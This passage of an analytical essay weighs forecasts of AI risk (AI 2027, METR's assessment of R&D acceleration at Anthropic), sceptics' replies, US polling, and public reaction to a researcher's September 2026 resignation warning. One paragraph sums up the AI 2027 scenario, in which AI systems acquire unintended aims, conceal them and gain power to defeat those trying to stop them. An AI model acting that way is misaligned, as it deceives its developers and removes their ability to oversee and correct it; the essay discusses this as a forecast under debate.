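Bregman relies instead on the track records of people who made predictions about AI itself. The technology critic Ed Zitron wrote in 2024 that generative AI had peaked. According to Bregman, the engineer Dan Luu checked 26 of Zitron's predictions and found 25 of them wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, correctly predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and do tasks, and hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots. Kokotajlo later became the lead author of *AI 2027*, and Bregman thinks we should listen to him.

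People who have predicted AI well are a better guide to AI than people who feared coffee. But Bregman compares one of the least successful sceptics with one of the most successful forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor fit neither of his groups, because they accept that AI methods may improve very fast but doubt that the consequences will follow as quickly.

The forecasters' grades for their own predictions are also more mixed than Bregman's praise suggests. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) put measurable progress at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) then brought forward Kokotajlo's median date for one milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human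 software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The forecasters deserve credit for publishing their corrections, but a forecast that moves by more than a year within a few months is not very precise.

Bregman's newest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data that included results from unreleased models. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic's researchers were still using AI mainly as an assistant.

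Bregman reports the two main numbers correctly but leaves out how uncertain they are. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two of METR's caveats, that the tasks are easy to check and so may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

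Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. Anthropic was hiding them from its rivals rather than from a public it expected to panic, but readers still have to take METR's word. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR accepts no payment for assessing risks, but companies have given it access to their models.

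Bregman's claim that the world is running five months ahead of *AI 2027* comes from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), some of whom also wrote the scenario, and not from METR. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* uses METR's figures to estimate that AI's own contribution was making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past, which the scenario did not expect until five months later. Raising a speed-up of 2 to the power of 0.8 gives 1.74, close to their number. The same calculation gives about 1.2 if the true speed-up is 1.3, and 2.4 if it is 3. At 1.2 the lead over the scenario would shrink and might disappear, while at 2.4 it would grow. In August even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November, so the report supports their alarm but also shows that their model was wrong.

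### Sceptics' replies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks make AI look much more capable than it is at work. He used data that OpenAI and Google released about tasks inside their own companies. At Google, AI succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes. The equivalent task length at OpenAI was about 16 minutes, after he adjusted for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Benchmark estimates were 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI one.

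Exponential progress could cover a 33-fold gap quickly. Kokotajlo estimated in April that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every four months. Five doublings are a 32-fold increase, so at that pace the length of real tasks AI can complete would reach the present benchmark figure in about 20 months. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real tasks lengthened much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. If that continues, the gap will keep widening.

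Naam also questions what caused Anthropic's acceleration. He says some of it came from catching up with competitors. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. The two findings may be compatible, since money also pays for staff, data and experiments. But if Imas and Garicano are right, METR's 80 percent is probably too high.

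Even a perfect forecast of what AI can do would not establish that catastrophe will follow. In *AI 2027*, the machines also have to acquire aims their makers did not intend, conceal them, and gain enough power to defeat everyone who tries to stop them. Kokotajlo's success in predicting how many people would use chatbots doesn't show that he can predict these developments. Similarly, interwar strategists foresaw that bombers would become very destructive but were wrong about how civilians would respond to being bombed.

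Some of the people closest to the evidence treat the two questions separately. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz, who is very worried about AI, called loss of control during 2027 a realistic but unlikely possibility.

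The forecasters' record is still relevant, because many people dismissed the danger because they thought AI would never become capable enough. Suppose that a catastrophe requires five steps in order, starting with AI becoming highly capable, and that each step has a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is about 3 percent. If AI does become that capable, the chance doubles to about 6 percent. That is a good reason to worry more, but no forecaster has a track record on any of the four remaining steps.

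## Who is alarmed about AI, and what telling the public does

Surveys of Americans about AI show nearly the opposite of the pattern that the idea of elite panic suggests, in which people in authority worry while ordinary people cope. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares answers to the same questions from 5,410 randomly chosen adults and 1,013 people who work on AI and had written for or spoken at AI conferences. Both groups answered between August and October 2024.

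| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned that AI will give people inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
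| More worried that government will regulate too little than too much | 56% | about 60% |

On AI, experts and the public were about equally worried about false information and weak regulation. Experts were more pessimistic about truck drivers, with 62 percent expecting fewer such jobs, compared with 33 percent of the public. The two groups differed on whether AI would benefit them personally, but both could be right, because an AI researcher will probably gain from AI and someone who answers the phone for an insurance company may well not.

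People who speak at conferences are only part of the elite, and those who replied may differ from those who didn't. The experts also disagree with one another. Of the men, 63 percent expected AI to be good for the country, but only 36 percent of the women did. Six in ten experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at companies. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, describes two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control.

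### Worry, priorities and behaviour

People can tell a pollster that AI worries them without ranking it high among their worries or changing what they do. Pollsters call an issue's rank among people's worries its salience.

According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 37 percent in 2021. Nearly all of that increase had happened by 2024, but concern among adults under 30 has kept rising and reached 55 percent.

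Use of AI has grown along with worry about it. A March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, reported in Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026), found that 80 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI. But 51 percent used it to research topics, up from 37 percent a year earlier, and the share who had never used it had fallen to 27 percent. People can easily both use AI and worry about it. A science teacher in Utah told the Associated Press that she regularly uses AI to write assignments and is deeply concerned about its effects on children.

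People also worry more about others' jobs than about their own. Pew found that 71 percent of adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that only 27 percent of workers fear that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from the year before. The gap resembles the third-person effect, but it needn't involve any error. If AI were going to eliminate one job in ten, everyone could correctly expect fewer jobs while nine in ten workers correctly expected to keep theirs.

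### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and posted seven messages on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent. Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

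The next day Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Amodei then published a plan to keep building, as paddo (2026) points out in the blog post *I Agree With Jacob*.

By 13 September Coxon's thread had 169 million views, though from fewer people, since many readers must have seen it more than once. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that others had given the same warning before. The episode is therefore a rough natural test of what happens when an old warning reaches a much larger audience.

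The alarm crossed political lines. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* (2026), a Turkish report, quotes worried reactions from the investor Bill Ackman, the former Democratic presidential candidate Andrew Yang, the left-wing broadcaster Krystal Ball, and Alex Berenson, a writer best known for opposing Covid-19 restrictions. Berenson wanted a global commission on the risks of AI.

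President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax", and on 19 September he wrote that the existing justice system could deal with anything bad. After meeting technology executives at the White House later that month, he said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

Polls in the following weeks found that the public was uneasy but not desperate. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use AI to harm others. Respondents wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China, which is hard to do while slowing down unless China slows down too. A week later, 64 percent of respondents to an Associated Press-NORC poll said AI was developing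 too fast, and about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep it under human control, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

From 9 to 13 October, ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults about particular dangers. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the results:

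- 73 percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems.
- 65 percent saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs.
- 62 percent saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it.
- 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction.

In the same poll 57 percent said AI was bad for society, but half said it was good for them personally.

It is hard to say how much of this worry Coxon caused. Opposition to local data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, gives one rough comparison between spring and autumn. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, put it at seven in ten in May, and the October poll put it at 72 percent. Two polls with different methods can easily differ by two points even if opinion hasn't changed. Opposition to data centres is also a poor measure of the fear of extinction, because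 people object mainly to their noise and their effect on electricity bills and water.

Trump's reassurances do not seem to have persuaded many people, since two-thirds disapproved of his handling of AI in both the September and October polls. But 92 percent of Democrats disapproved in October and 80 percent of his most loyal supporters approved, so the answers may reflect people's opinions of Trump more than their opinions of AI.

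### What voters did

On 3 November, voters decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the side opposing development won 40. Yet AI came last among the issues that voters gave as the reason for their vote. One percent named it, according to the firm of the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, whom Mills (2026) quotes in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Just before the election, voters' top priorities were the economy, health care and the war with Iran, according to Saad (2026) in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*.

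If the pollster let each voter name only one reason, the 1 percent understates how many cared about AI, because anyone who ranked it second would not be counted. The gap between that figure and the October poll is still striking. Among 1,000 voters who matched both results, about 330 would think there is a high risk that AI will wipe out humanity, and 10 would say AI drove their vote. Even if all 10 were among the 330, the other 320 would have voted mainly for some other reason.

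Voters who told the pollster that extinction was a high risk may not have quite meant it, since saying so committed them to nothing. They may also have had no candidate to vote for on the issue. In October, 49 percent of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI, and a voter who expects both candidates to do nothing about extinction has reason to choose between them on something else, such as health care. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters felt that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, and were not angry about any one thing AI was doing.

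People argued, answered surveys, and voted against having a data centre nearby, all within the ordinary rules, and none of this amounts to panic. A *Fortune* reporter wrote that such warnings leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next", but acknowledged that this was how it felt to someone who covers AI every day (Fortune (2026)).

The absence of panic is weak evidence of resilience, though, because a danger that may arrive within ten years doesn't create the usual conditions for panic flight. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that he could imagine self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. He sounded more resigned than resilient when he said of AI in general, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

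### Experiments with frightening headlines

Many critics object that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated various risks.

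The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, roughly equivalent to one reader in four moving up a point. Ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms also rose slightly, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the 0.12-point rise could be due to chance. People in the third experiment thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

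One result offers some evidence that extinction headlines distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered ratings of how serious those harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. If all 69 were false and each had a 5 percent chance of looking true by luck, three or four would be expected to look true. After correction for the number of hypotheses, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Such a narrow miss would be a poor reason to ignore the drop, but the third and largest experiment repeated the test and found none.

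Five headlines are little exposure compared with weeks of news, and the ratings don't show whether anyone later lost sleep or wrote to a legislator. The distraction argument is also largely about institutions. A reader can worry about both extinction and biased hiring software, but a parliamentary committee with one day for AI has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction draws away funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

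Some critics add that talk of extinction brings AI companies investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry about extinction. This fits the order of events in 2022 and 2023 better, although the worry may later have brought in some money too.

Research on other frightening messages suggests what makes a warning useful. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 people and found that the messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical person who received a frightening message scored higher than about 61 percent of those who did not. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do. Most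 concerned health, where the advice is often simple, such as getting a vaccination. The truck driver has no equivalent, though Bregman's list of things his viewers can do is at least an attempt to supply one.

### Two accusations of elite panic

Critics of the warnings and critics of the reassurances both blame elites, the first for frightening people and the second for keeping them calm.

The Spectator Australia column *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (May 2026) calls AI alarm an "elite boondoggle". It mocks a documentary about Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive who warns of superior machines, and argues that educated liberals enjoy such warnings because the remedy is more committees, institutes and jobs for people like them. The columnist adds that every new technology since the printing press has brought on "elite panic".

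The columnist's charges of panic and self-interested exaggeration don't fit together very well, because someone who is really terrified isn't exaggerating the danger to get a seat on a board. Oil companies had good commercial reasons to keep their tankers off the rocks, but some still ran aground. This weakens the columnist's other argument, that AI companies need no new rules because a rogue chatbot would destroy their businesses.

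Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues more carefully that AI should not be regulated as though it were one thing, because it is a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and defence. He thinks existing laws, with some changes, can deal with each use. This makes sense for a hospital's diagnostic software, because medical regulators know what safe software should do. The approach is less useful when the danger comes from a model that its developer is still testing and that has no particular use yet.

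Lind supports his argument by saying that Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, both favour existing law. But in the post he quotes, Khan wrote that the government "can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws", which does not mean that existing laws are enough. His title also fits poorly with the findings of Britain's official Covid-19 inquiry, which blamed early inaction more than alarm.

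The best reason to fear alarm is what governments may do in response, even when everyone acts in good faith. New Humanist warns that frightened democracies adopt emergency powers and may be slow to restore the freedoms they suspend.

In Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball accepts that AI threatens jobs, privacy and democracy, but thinks talk of extinction serves the industry by presenting its products as the work of geniuses. He complains that journalists rarely ask what qualifies Coxon and Hubinger to estimate the chance of human extinction. That is a good question, since training a language model is a different skill from predicting the end of humanity. But it applies equally to the linguists and sociologists he wants journalists to consult, because nobody has experience of human extinction.

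The opposite accusation is that elites have told the public too little. Coxon wrote that senior people in the industry tone down their language for the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If this is true, it resembles the softened announcements at Three Mile Island, except that the executives feared ridicule rather than public panic. Trump rejected a slowdown mainly because of competition with China. Clarke and Chess's idea that elites fear the public will panic therefore explains little of what happened in September. It also became harder to accuse Anthropic of hiding the view that AI could kill everyone after Hubinger said so in public and Amodei largely agreed with Coxon.

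Elites were divided. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport, a computer scientist, was appalled by Hubinger's reply. He argued in a follow-up that nobody has any idea how to build the superintelligent machines that Anthropic's staff fear.

### Who gains from alarm, and who gains from calm

People who suspect that the alarm is self-serving disagree about whom it serves. The Spectator's column says it serves regulators and academics at the expense of technology companies, while Ball thinks it serves the companies. In *AI alarmism is all too human*, Pitcher (2026) says that somebody from the industry predicts doom whenever AI drops out of the news, because attention brings investment. Schneier on Security (2023) had already described a "tech elite" with enormous power to shape the conversation. Each suspicion may be right about some people. But if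 alarm is suspect both when it hurts the industry and when it helps, every warning is suspect.

Some elites have spent money to promote calm about AI. Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*, reports that billionaires including the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put tens of millions of dollars into the midterm elections to elect candidates friendly to AI and to lobby for light regulation. Four technology companies alone planned to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure that year. Pro-AI groups struggled to turn the political spending into victories, according to Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*.

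Brockman's donations are some evidence against the theory that fear is good for the industry. If frightened voters helped OpenAI, its president would have little reason to fund candidates who promise to leave it alone. But a company might still benefit from a reputation for making something dangerously powerful while disliking the rules that result. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea that fear of AI is a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false", because researchers were worrying about extinction decades before these companies existed (openparliament.ca). He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate. This history shows that the companies didn't invent the fear, but it doesn't rule out that they exploit it.

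Coxon's finances count against the simplest version of the interest claim. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. He still holds shares in OpenAI, but he accused that company too. He may have gained fame, which can be valuable, but he could hardly have expected 169 million views.

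A speaker's motives affect how much his word should count. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that a danger is real, and a company's employee then warns you about it. If he had nothing to gain, he might give the warning nine times in ten when the danger is real and one time in ten when it isn't, and your estimate should rise to 50 percent. If a scare would raise the value of his shares, he might give the warning six times in ten even when the danger isn't real, and your estimate should rise only to about 14 percent. At worst, he would give the warning just as often whether or not the danger is real, and your estimate should stay at 10 percent.

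His motive can therefore make his warning worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the danger less likely than it seemed before he spoke. The same reasoning applies to a senator who takes the industry's money and says there is nothing to fear. Many Americans already seem to discount what companies tell them. In a CBS News poll from May 2026, large majorities thought AI companies were promoting the technology to give themselves more power and to replace human workers (CBS News (2026)).

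Giving up the shares suggests that Coxon believes what he wrote, but he might believe it even if it were false. He and Hubinger worked for the same company and had probably heard many of the same arguments, so they hardly count as two independent warnings. Anyone who wants to know whether they are right has to examine those arguments.
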